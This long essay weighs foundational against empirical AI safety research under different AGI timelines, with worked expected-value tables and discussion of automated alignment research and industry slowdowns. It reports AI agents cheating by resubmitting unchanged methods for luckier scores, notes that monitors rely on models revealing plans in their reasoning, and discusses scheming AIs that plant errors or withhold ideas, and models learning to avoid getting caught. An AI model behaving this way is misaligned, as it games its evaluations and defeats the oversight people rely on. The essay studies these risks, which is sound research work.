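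Fast AI progress also changed part of the plan. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a competition in which teams would build specialised AI for the programme. In November 2025 the programme's director at the time, David Dalrymple, cancelled the competition because he expected general models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs, which the programme will apply first to cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come afterwards, from other people. She compares its most ambitious goal to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. The first commercial database to use SQL, a language based on that model, went on sale nine years later.

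Preference learning avoided these difficulties because customers liked the result. A company would adopt a theory that makes its model safer but no more useful only if regulation required it, the company felt morally obliged to, or the theory was very cheap to apply.

### The case for trying whatever the date

People who think foundational research is necessary argue that present methods can't show how a model will behave in a situation nobody can safely test. A company can observe a model in training and evaluations, but it can't run a trial in which the model has a real chance to seize power. Resolution doubts that the AI companies' experiments will give anyone grounds for confidence before the companies train a superintelligence. It hopes to prove, under stated assumptions, that certain training methods lead to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour. Its researchers don't expect to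 prove this for neural networks themselves, so the theorems would guide practice without guaranteeing the outcome.

Christiano argues that when developers penalise bad behaviour, a model may learn either to behave well or to avoid getting caught. Both earn the same reward, so more training of the same kind can't favour one over the other. He puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20% to 30%, meaning that companies could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The methods could all fail together, since most of them depend on either training happening to produce good motives or people recognising a dangerous action when they see one.

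If that happened, governments and companies might slow down, but he thinks the slowdown would last months or years, not decades. Those years would be chaotic, and few people would be free to invent a new approach from scratch, so some people should work on one now.

Foundational safety research can be worthwhile even if AGI arrives early and the research is unlikely to succeed. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is a small reduction, but he believes few projects of similar size offer as much. However, he runs ARC and is recruiting for it, and nobody outside can check the 10% estimate.

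*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI to the steam engine, which needed a science before people could prevent disasters. But Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish the beginnings of thermodynamics until 1824. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century without the theory, and learned a good deal from explosions. Whether that approach would be tolerable with AI depends on whether anyone would still be able to learn from the first serious failure.

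### The case for working on something else

One objection is that foundational research can't finish in time. MIRI's shift to policy reflects this concern and doesn't count against the need for foundations. MIRI thinks current understanding is far below what aligning a superintelligence would require, and it hoped policy work would secure the decades that such understanding might take. If an international halt succeeded, foundational research would become more valuable because it would have time to finish.

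The other objection is that theorists may be studying the wrong systems. MIRI wrote its 2014 agenda three years before the transformer, when few people expected AGI to grow out of programs that predict text. ARC's results so far concern untrained networks. Christiano replies that his 2016 essay, which assumed that large neural networks trained by reinforcement learning might reach human level, still describes AI well in 2026. He expects smaller changes between now and superhuman AI than in the past ten years.

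A later AGI date weakens one of these objections and strengthens the other. If AGI comes in 2028, it will probably resemble today's models, so a theory of those models would fit it, but hardly anyone could finish one by then. If AGI comes in 2038, researchers would have time to finish, but the design may have changed as much by then as it did between 2014 and 2026. A later date therefore helps theorists less than the lag table suggests, especially those who study one kind of network. Agent foundations is less exposed to design changes because it aims to describe any system that pursues goals.

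One argument for empirical work is that it gives rapid feedback. Ouyang and colleagues valued the feedback they got from working on systems that customers used, even though this work taught them nothing directly about superhuman systems. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* guesses that short timelines make long-term theory about ten times less useful, even if later AI systems could take it up, because it takes time away from work on existing models or policy.

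Christiano accepts much of this. He estimates a 70% to 80% chance that existing methods could in principle work all the way to superhuman AI. If they can, he thinks disaster would most likely come from companies applying them carelessly or with too little effort, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He wants most alignment researchers to work on the scientific understanding of current systems and a few to look for fundamentally new methods. So he disagrees with people who favour empirical work mainly about whether anyone should be looking for new methods.

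A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that there are "existing methods" to rely on. As far as they can tell, models from different companies caused this year's cybersecurity incidents at roughly similar rates, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. If that is right, empirical work has been less effective than its supporters think, which weakens the case for moving money from theory to experiments.

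### Evidence that would decide it

The AGI date can't settle this dispute. Whether AGI arrives in 2028 or fifty years from now, foundational research is needed only if present methods will fail for superintelligence. The most useful evidence would show whether good behaviour lasts as models become more capable. If a company trained a model not to cheat, then examined its internals or observed it when it couldn't tell it was being watched, and found that cheating had become rare there too, that would favour empirical work. If cheating became rare only in situations like those in training, and this pattern grew stronger with each more capable model, the case for foundational research would be much stronger. Incident rates would also help. If companies that invest heavily in alignment have clearly fewer incidents in 2027, the commenter's doubt will look mistaken.

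ARC's research should soon produce evidence of whether its approach works. In the second half of 2026, Christiano wrote that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months, which means during 2027. The first thing to look for is a small trained network whose behaviour ARC can estimate better from its structure than by sampling. A researcher at ARC says that good examples of this kind would be a huge win and continued failure "a huge red flag". Singular learning theory has already made correct predictions in research settings, so it faces a harder test. It would need to predict how a frontier model will behave in a new situation before anyone measures it, and more accurately than an experienced engineer could guess.

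The clearest sign of adoption would be an AI company changing how it trains a frontier model because of a theoretical result, and keeping the change after seeing what it costs. Resolution expects some of its ideas to reach practice this way, as improvements to existing training methods, long before any theory is complete. If none of them has done so by the end of 2028, five years after Timaeus began, singular learning theory will have taken longer to reach practice than preference learning did, despite having a larger research budget than preference learning ever had.

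## Leaving unfinished research for AI systems to complete

The lags in the previous section are for research done entirely by people. If AI systems that can do research arrive while a theory is half finished, they might complete it. Vladimir Nesov made this argument in April 2025 in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*.

When AI researchers arrive, someone has to decide what they work on. If people have developed a line of research far enough to describe it clearly, they can tell the AI to pursue it. Otherwise they must rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising. The better people understand a direction, the more precisely they can instruct an AI, so partial progress helps even if it comes only months before takeoff. Nesov thinks this matters most for agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), because work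 on language models is likelier to find uses soon anyway. His argument doesn't need AGI to be late, but it does need four other things:

1. The AI is good enough at research to make progress on the problem.
2. People can tell whether its results are right.
3. Whoever controls the AI trusts it enough to use it for this work, and chooses to.
4. Enough time remains between the arrival of such AI and the arrival of AI too dangerous to control.

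If each of these has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7^4, or 24%. The theorist with the nine-year project had a 40% chance of finishing before AGI. If an AI could complete her work in 24% of the remaining cases, the chance that she or the AI finishes it rises to 54%. But if the AI would have found the same theory without her notes in half of the cases where it completes her work, her unfinished work adds only seven percentage points.

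### Safety problems with a score

AI has done best on safety problems where a computer can score the answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults of language models to reduce, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. For each fault, the process went like this:

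1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Once a monitoring AI had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see it. They then tried again.

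Each method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. The rules forbade copying good behaviour from a stronger model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the original model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every fault, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

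For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents had roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of that many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. The scoring rule also favored the agents, because it took the geometric mean of the benchmark results. A method that closed 60% of the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would score zero, even though its ordinary average is 45%. An agent could see the zero and fix the weak spot, while the human researchers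 had only one attempt. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

Chen and colleagues also tested something close to Nesov's claim. In 30 runs, they told the agents to try a human idea faithfully and then improve or abandon it, and in 30 others they let the agents choose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, so the agents didn't need a person to tell them where to start on these problems.

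They did need earlier human research, however. Both sets of runs began with the survey of published work, and when Chen and colleagues removed it in a single trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% built on one published technique. This suggests that AI systems will use the research people leave behind if it is published, but will tend to follow the dominant approach, so a theorist with an obscure agenda can't count on them to find it.

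Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier study, found more benefit from human direction. Nine agents did much better when each started from a different vague hint, because without hints they soon settled on similar ideas. Prescribing a step-by-step workflow made their results much worse. But in the August study, giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference, so the benefit of hints may depend on the task.

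Methods that work on small models don't always work on the models companies sell. The best method from the earlier study closed 97% of the gap it was designed to close, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. When Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, it found no statistically significant improvement. In a more successful later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% may overstate the improvement, since Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the figure.

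### Research questions without a score

Most of the work a theorist would leave unfinished has no benchmark. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

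The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours and stopped after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws the researchers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the project. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

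Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading. The lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Companies have released stronger models since. But the results suggest what an inherited agenda could add. The original authors deliberately gave no hints about promising approaches. A theorist could leave such hints, for example that one idea looks hopeless in small experiments but works in large ones. Agents that execute well but have poor judgment should benefit from these hints if they remember to use them. The agents in this study increasingly forgot their instructions and even exceeded the page limit.

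An unfinished agenda is therefore most valuable while AI can carry out research but can't choose directions well. Earlier systems can't use the agenda, and later ones may not need it. Help Net Security reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI keeps to that schedule and the new system has good judgement about research directions, the useful period could last as little as 18 months.

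### Why conceptual work is harder to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improved | Reducing a model's rate of sycophantic answers |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and proofs | Finding which parts of a network produce a false answer |
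| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding what makes a system an agent |

The categories depend on how the work can be checked, not on how much insight it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because its mathematics and predictions could be tested. People have long argued about philosophy and futurism without much agreement, which suggests that they are poor at recognising right answers in those fields. People who can't recognise a good answer can't train an AI to give one or tell when it has.

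Mistakes in safety research can also do more harm. A company can try again after a flawed idea ruins a training run. But if it accepts a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe, the error may remain undiscovered until the model has done serious damage.

Some work in agent foundations is easy to check, and some is very hard. A computer can confirm that a proof about an ideal agent is valid, but not that the proof's definition of an agent fits the system a company is about to release.

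Carlsmith proposes to automate empirical safety research first and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. In one experiment, physicists who can't evaluate string theory would try to reproduce recent results in the field with the help of an AI that had never seen them. If some way of working with the AI reliably led the physicists to the right answers, people could try it on conceptual safety research. The plan is sensible, but most of the theorist's agenda would have to wait for a large amount of empirical work.

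AI systems that do research could mislead people even if they are honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, or the same mistake many times. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false and would make every conclusion wrong if it were, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

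### Who would use the AI, and on what

Automated researchers already cheat occasionally. Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

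These findings provide little evidence about an AI that schemes, meaning one that secretly pursues its own goals. Such an AI could plant errors or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful work from it if they checked every result rigorously, but he finds the prospect scary and would look for another plan first. A scheming AI would be least reliable for conceptual research, where results are hardest to check.

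Even if an AI is trustworthy, somebody has to assign it the theorist's problem. One commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* predicted that AI companies' agents would ignore any research agenda the companies' leaders didn't respect. Another replied that outside researchers could use the public models. Others expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, and perhaps to withhold their best models. Later events partly support the pessimists. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest system because the company had deliberately limited the public version's ability to do frontier AI research. A theorist who works outside the companies may therefore need their support long before she has a finished result.

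### How much time the AI would need

Suppose capable AI researchers arrive at the end of 2031, when the theorist has completed five of her nine years. If they work ten times as fast as she does, they would finish her remaining four years of work in about five months, but at three times her speed they would need 16 months. A six-month gap before dangerous AI would be long enough in the first case and far too short in the second, even before allowing time to check the theory and apply it. Adding more copies may not help much if each step depends on the one before.

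Safety research may also speed up less than the research that makes AI more capable. Chen and colleagues could try so many methods because each took half an hour to train, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an agent works for days, and measuring it could take many long runs. Carlsmith concludes that slowing AI development would remain extremely important even with automated safety research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI also hopes the industry will slow down.

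### A wrong agenda, or a convenient argument

Charbel-Raphaël, the commenter who guessed that short timelines make long-term theory about ten times less useful, also doubted that current agent foundations research is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, passing it on to AI systems could entrench bad ideas.

The August study suggests that a bad starting point does little harm when results are scored, because the agents could see that an idea was failing and drop it. Conceptual research has no such score, so thousands of AI researchers could all build on one mistaken definition, and their agreement would look like confirmation. People can reduce this risk by leaving several agendas that rest on different assumptions and stating those assumptions openly.

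Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since the argument gives theorists a reason to continue work they already like. The argument could still be right, but theorists should be careful about how much they infer from it. It would support almost any unfinished project, so it can't show that a particular one deserves funding. It is also a stronger reason to explain existing ideas clearly than to spend five more years working on them privately. A theorist can test her motives by asking whether she would spend the next six months writing for a reader who knows none of her colleagues. If she would rather start another proof, the prospect of AI finishing her work is probably not her real reason for doing it.

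### A checklist for a usable agenda

An agenda that lives mainly in its creator's head is of little use to an AI, or to a new colleague. It should be public, so that a literature search finds it, and it should describe the goal precisely while leaving the method open. It should contain:

1. Open problems. State each one so that someone outside the field could tell whether a proposed answer addresses it. Define the terms, list the assumptions, and explain why a solution would make AI safer. Include any evidence that the approach can work at all.
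2. Tests of success. ARC has a good one, which is to predict a small trained network's behaviour more accurately from its structure than by sampling. Write the test down before anyone has results, as Chen and colleagues' agents had to do with their methods. Where no test exists, say which argument or discovery would show that the agenda is mistaken.
3. Recorded failures. For each abandoned idea, say what people tried, how thoroughly they tried it, and what would make it worth another attempt. Separate the ideas that a proof rules out from those that failed in one small experiment. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents missed this difference and concluded from a few failed attempts that no solution of that type existed. Keep the drafts, code and meeting notes too, since Bowkis and colleagues suggest using such records to test whether agents can continue a project.
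4. Worked examples. Take several solved problems from the first question to the final answer, including the wrong turns and the reasons for each choice. Carlsmith warns that alignment is a young field with few examples for an AI to learn from. Keep one solution unpublished, give a current AI system the rest of the agenda, and see whether it can find the missing answer. Where it goes wrong, the agenda may need a clearer explanation.

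## Dividing research effort across possible dates

A researcher who has a forecast for AGI and an estimate of how long her project needs can combine the two. She divides the future into periods, works out what the project would be worth if AGI arrived in each one, and adds up the results:

value = sum over periods of (probability × leverage × chance of success in time × size of benefit)

The probability is the chance that AGI arrives in that period. Leverage is how much successful safety work would change the outcome if AGI arrived then. Success in time means somebody has finished the work and put it to use before the deadline. The benefit is how much this project would help, compared with other projects, if it succeeded.

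The two projects in this example are invented and cost the same. Leverage and benefit are 1 throughout, and the forecast gives early AGI a higher probability than the invented forecaster in the first section did.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Foundational project succeeds in time | Empirical project succeeds in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 2030 to 2036 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
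| 2037 or later | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The foundational project scores 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.34 for the empirical project. The empirical project's chances fall the later AGI arrives, because its methods are for today's models, which companies may have replaced by then.

Suppose the researcher then reads METR's assessment of Anthropic and changes her probabilities to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. She may also decide that AI systems could finish an unfinished theory, which raises the foundational project's chance in the first period from 0.02 to 0.15.

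| Assumptions | Foundational | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| More weight on early AGI | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| The same, with AI able to finish the theory | 0.22 | 0.43 |

With these success chances, and if both projects would be equally beneficial, the foundational project is the better choice only if AGI by the end of 2029 is less than about 25% likely (keeping the other two periods in proportion). Otherwise, its benefit has to be larger than the empirical project's: 1.4 times as large under the original forecast, and 3.4 times as large under the revised one, or twice as large if AI can finish the theory. Someone convinced that present methods will fail for superintelligence could easily think a working theory is worth that much more.

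The chances of success are as uncertain as the dates. If the theorist halves her chances for the two later periods, because most new ideas never work, the foundational score falls from 0.25 to 0.13. The large shift towards early AGI lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. So it is probably a mistake for a researcher to spend weeks refining her timeline and only five minutes estimating her project's chances.

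### Leverage at different dates

Setting leverage to 1 for every date assumes that a success matters equally whenever AGI comes. People often argue that it matters more if AGI comes early, because few people are preparing for that case and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought accepts both points but thinks the argument leaves out a lot. Its analysis compares three dates by which AI might have fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

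A later date leaves more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism movement, which supports much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. But governments and other institutions would also have longer to notice the problem, so each extra researcher might make less difference.

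Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Two of the analysts each guessed four probabilities for each date:

1. No tiny group ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources.
2. No other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a great-power war, ruins the future.
3. Enough of the people with power have good values.
4. Those people don't settle on bad ideas too early, and can cooperate with people whose values differ.

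Multiplying the four gives a rough value for the future if there is no AI takeover. It came out 30% to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It was also 55% to 90% higher for 2035 than for 2045, when the analysts think China is as likely as the United States to be in the lead. (For 2045, one analyst's guesses multiply to 0.16, although the published figure is 0.14. Correcting this lowers the 90% to about 75%.)

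If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. It doubts that funders could, because nobody can train researchers and build organisations quickly enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027.

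These differences barely affect the worked example. Weights of 1, 1.4 and 0.85 for the three periods roughly match the analysts' guesses. With the original probabilities, they give 0.26 for the foundational project and 0.38 for the empirical one. The ranking would change only if work had about half as much leverage in the early period as in the other two. The analysts also write that a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first.

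For work that aims to improve the future if there is no AI takeover, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, Forethought instead tentatively recommends planning for AGI more than ten years away. This work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely with a slow takeoff and more years to prepare.

### Ord's advice and Hobbhahn's plan

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought discusses how to plan with a very wide forecast, such as his own 80% range for transformative AI of three to a hundred years. He thinks society should put somewhat more effort into the early dates than their probability alone warrants, because it is least prepared for them. He thinks governments and academics do far too little to hedge against early AGI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are close to betting on it.

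His example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence on the world. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Under the first section's invented forecast, which gives AGI a 35% chance by the end of 2031, a book begun in January 2027 would keep 65%. For someone who thinks AGI before 2032 is 80% likely, it would keep only 20%.

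Ord also guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. A gifted theorist who would be a mediocre engineer might lose more by switching than by risking a late finish. Ord does accept a second argument for quick work, that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

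If AGI comes late, the companies, politicians and technology will be different by then. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans tailored to today's conditions, to avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens by 2030, and to spend less time on the daily AI news.

In early 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked what an AI company should do if it expected AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He assumed there would be no major alignment breakthrough before then. At a minimum, he wanted the company to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not secretly working against the company, and that nobody could steal it. That AI could then help make its successor safe.

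His plan has two layers. In the first he put the things he considered essential:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, and monitoring it
- precautions that would still work if a model were scheming
- a much better understanding of scheming
- tests of dangerous abilities
- security

The second layer includes better versions of existing training methods, interpretability and other basic research, openness about safety plans, and a stronger safety culture. Hobbhahn wanted basic research to continue, but thought that relying on it to solve the problem first was too risky with so little time.

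One reader pointed out that the plan leaves everything to the companies and omits any work that might involve governments. Another thought a company might skip some of the "essential" items and still avoid disaster. Hobbhahn agreed that he should have said the risk would be unacceptably high, not that catastrophe would follow.

Hobbhahn's advice and Ord's are compatible. Hobbhahn wants even people who consider early AGI only 10% likely to have a plan for it, and a field with thousands of people can prepare for AGI in 2028 and in 2040 at the same time, though each individual has to choose. Hobbhahn's list is most useful to people who work at an AI company or closely with one.

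### What the Summit attendees would fund

The February survey of Summit attendees also asked where the field should spend more or less. Respondents rated each area from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The clearest result was support for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This area averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more spending on it. Work on making the long-term future better averaged +0.51.

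Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the traditional focus of AI safety, averaged −0.14. Respondents whose median date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on it, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards spending less.

The split roughly fits Forethought's conclusions, since people who expect AGI later have more reason to work on what happens if there is no AI takeover. But people who expect AGI sooner also tended to think catastrophe was more likely, and that alone could make them want more spending on the risk from misaligned AI.

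Respondents could also name up to three kinds of work that deserved significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, pressure on companies, and US-China relations. Only 15% of respondents, about nine people, chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen.

This is weak evidence against starting a technical project. The question was about where to add resources, so respondents may have left out technical research because it already gets a large share. Jan Kulveit, who had objected to the choice of attendees, also found the spending question confusing. Some people may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget. The survey didn't separate foundational from empirical research, and it took place nine months before METR's assessment.

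Attendees also broadly agreed that AI safety lacks talented people more than money. If that is still true, a researcher who changes projects has more effect than a donor who redirects an amount equal to that researcher's salary.

### Slowing AI down to gain research time

People can change the date of AGI as well as predict it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says society may need the option to buy time. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

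On 30 November Amodei announced a first step. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and is moving more than a hundred other employees. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up some but far from all of the lost time. Amodei has warned that the delay will last longer if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

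The first section's invented forecaster gives the theorist's nine-year project a 40% chance of finishing before AGI. If a slowdown pushed back every possible AGI date by the same amount, the chance would change like this:

| Delay to AGI | Chance that the nine-year project finishes first |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Six weeks | Just under 41% |
| Seven months | 43% |
| Two years | 50% |
| Five years | 75% |

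A delay of several years across the whole industry would help a theorist more than almost anything she could do herself, but a six-week delay at one company would hardly help her.

Amodei also wants Congress to require a waiting period. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that it would last about 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, though they could use it for some safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The waiting period could matter more to the theorist than the postponed training run. If a new model did research ten times as fast as she does, it could do about two and a half years of her work in 90 days, but less than five months of it in 14. Somebody would still have to assign it the problem and check the results.

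In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project called for much more, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland (2026) responds to Amodei's second essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause immediately to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, he would restart development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

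Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and governments. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The main dispute is over how much time safety research still needs, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. One critic of Anthropic guesses that if the company used a three-month lead for safety work, the chance of an AI takeover might still be about 20%, but that two or three years used well would lower it substantially.

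Other opponents reject any slowdown. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that President Trump has warned that stricter safety rules could give China an advantage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, though his company makes its money selling chips to AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to obtain rules that protect it from competitors. Courts might also treat an agreement among the companies to slow down as an illegal cartel, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

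On the objection about China, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slower American industry would give them less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would cost part of the lead, but probably not all of it. If this is right, the United States could slow down by some months on its own. A slowdown that short wouldn't be enough for most foundational research. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore consistent with Lifland's view that a slowdown of many years needs an agreement.

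Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic's October share prospectus did mention a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The newsletter therefore accepts that Anthropic delayed something, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when to resume.

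Some researchers may wonder whether to campaign for a slowdown instead of doing research. Suppose a hundred equally valuable nine-year projects are under way. A two-year delay raises each one's chance of finishing before AGI by ten percentage points, so about ten more finish in time. A campaign with a 1% chance of winning that delay therefore adds an average of 0.1 finished projects. Starting one more project, with a 40% chance of finishing in time, adds 0.4. If the two take the same resources, the campaign is the better choice when its chance of success is above 4%. This estimate counts only research time and leaves out the other benefits of a slowdown and the cures and other advances it would postpone.

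### A doctoral student

Suppose a student begins a five-year doctorate in January 2027. Under the invented forecast, she has a 65% chance of graduating before AGI. Even if AGI comes first, the doctorate could be worthwhile, provided she has already published work that others can use. She should therefore choose a topic that can produce a complete result in the first year or so, and a supervisor who will let her change direction.

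The student's abilities may matter more than the forecast. If she is twice as likely to succeed at theory as the example assumes, and only average at experiments, theory scores 0.49 and experiments score 0.34 with the original probabilities. With more weight on early AGI, theory scores 0.25 and experiments score 0.43, but theory rises to 0.43 if AI can finish her work. A student with an unusual talent for theory can reasonably pursue it under all but the earliest forecasts, as long as she writes it up clearly as she goes.

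Three signs should make her reconsider:

- Every six months, she can give the best AI system available to her the problem she plans to work on next. If her supervisor would accept the AI's answer as a chapter, she should move to problems it can't solve, or to explaining her agenda well enough for AI to continue it.
- If eighteen months pass without a result that anyone outside her group can use, her estimate of success was probably too high, whatever happens to AGI forecasts.
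- If no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, she should give later dates more weight. Suppose she now gives equal weight to a view on which one is 60% likely to arrive in 2027 and a view on which it is 5% likely. If the year passes without one, the first view's weight falls from 50% to 30%. If a deliberate slowdown is the reason, she has learned much less about which view was right, though she has gained time.

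### A small institute

An institute with six researchers doesn't have to choose a single project. The rule ranks projects by what the first person on each would achieve, but later recruits usually add less, because the first ones take the best ideas. Suppose each additional person on a project adds 20% less than the one before. The institute should then place its researchers one at a time, putting each where she adds most:

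| Forecast | On empirical work | On foundational work |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 4 | 2 |
| Original probabilities, with AI able to finish the theory | 3 | 3 |
| More weight on early AGI | 6 | 0 |
| More weight on early AGI, with AI able to finish the theory | 5 | 1 |

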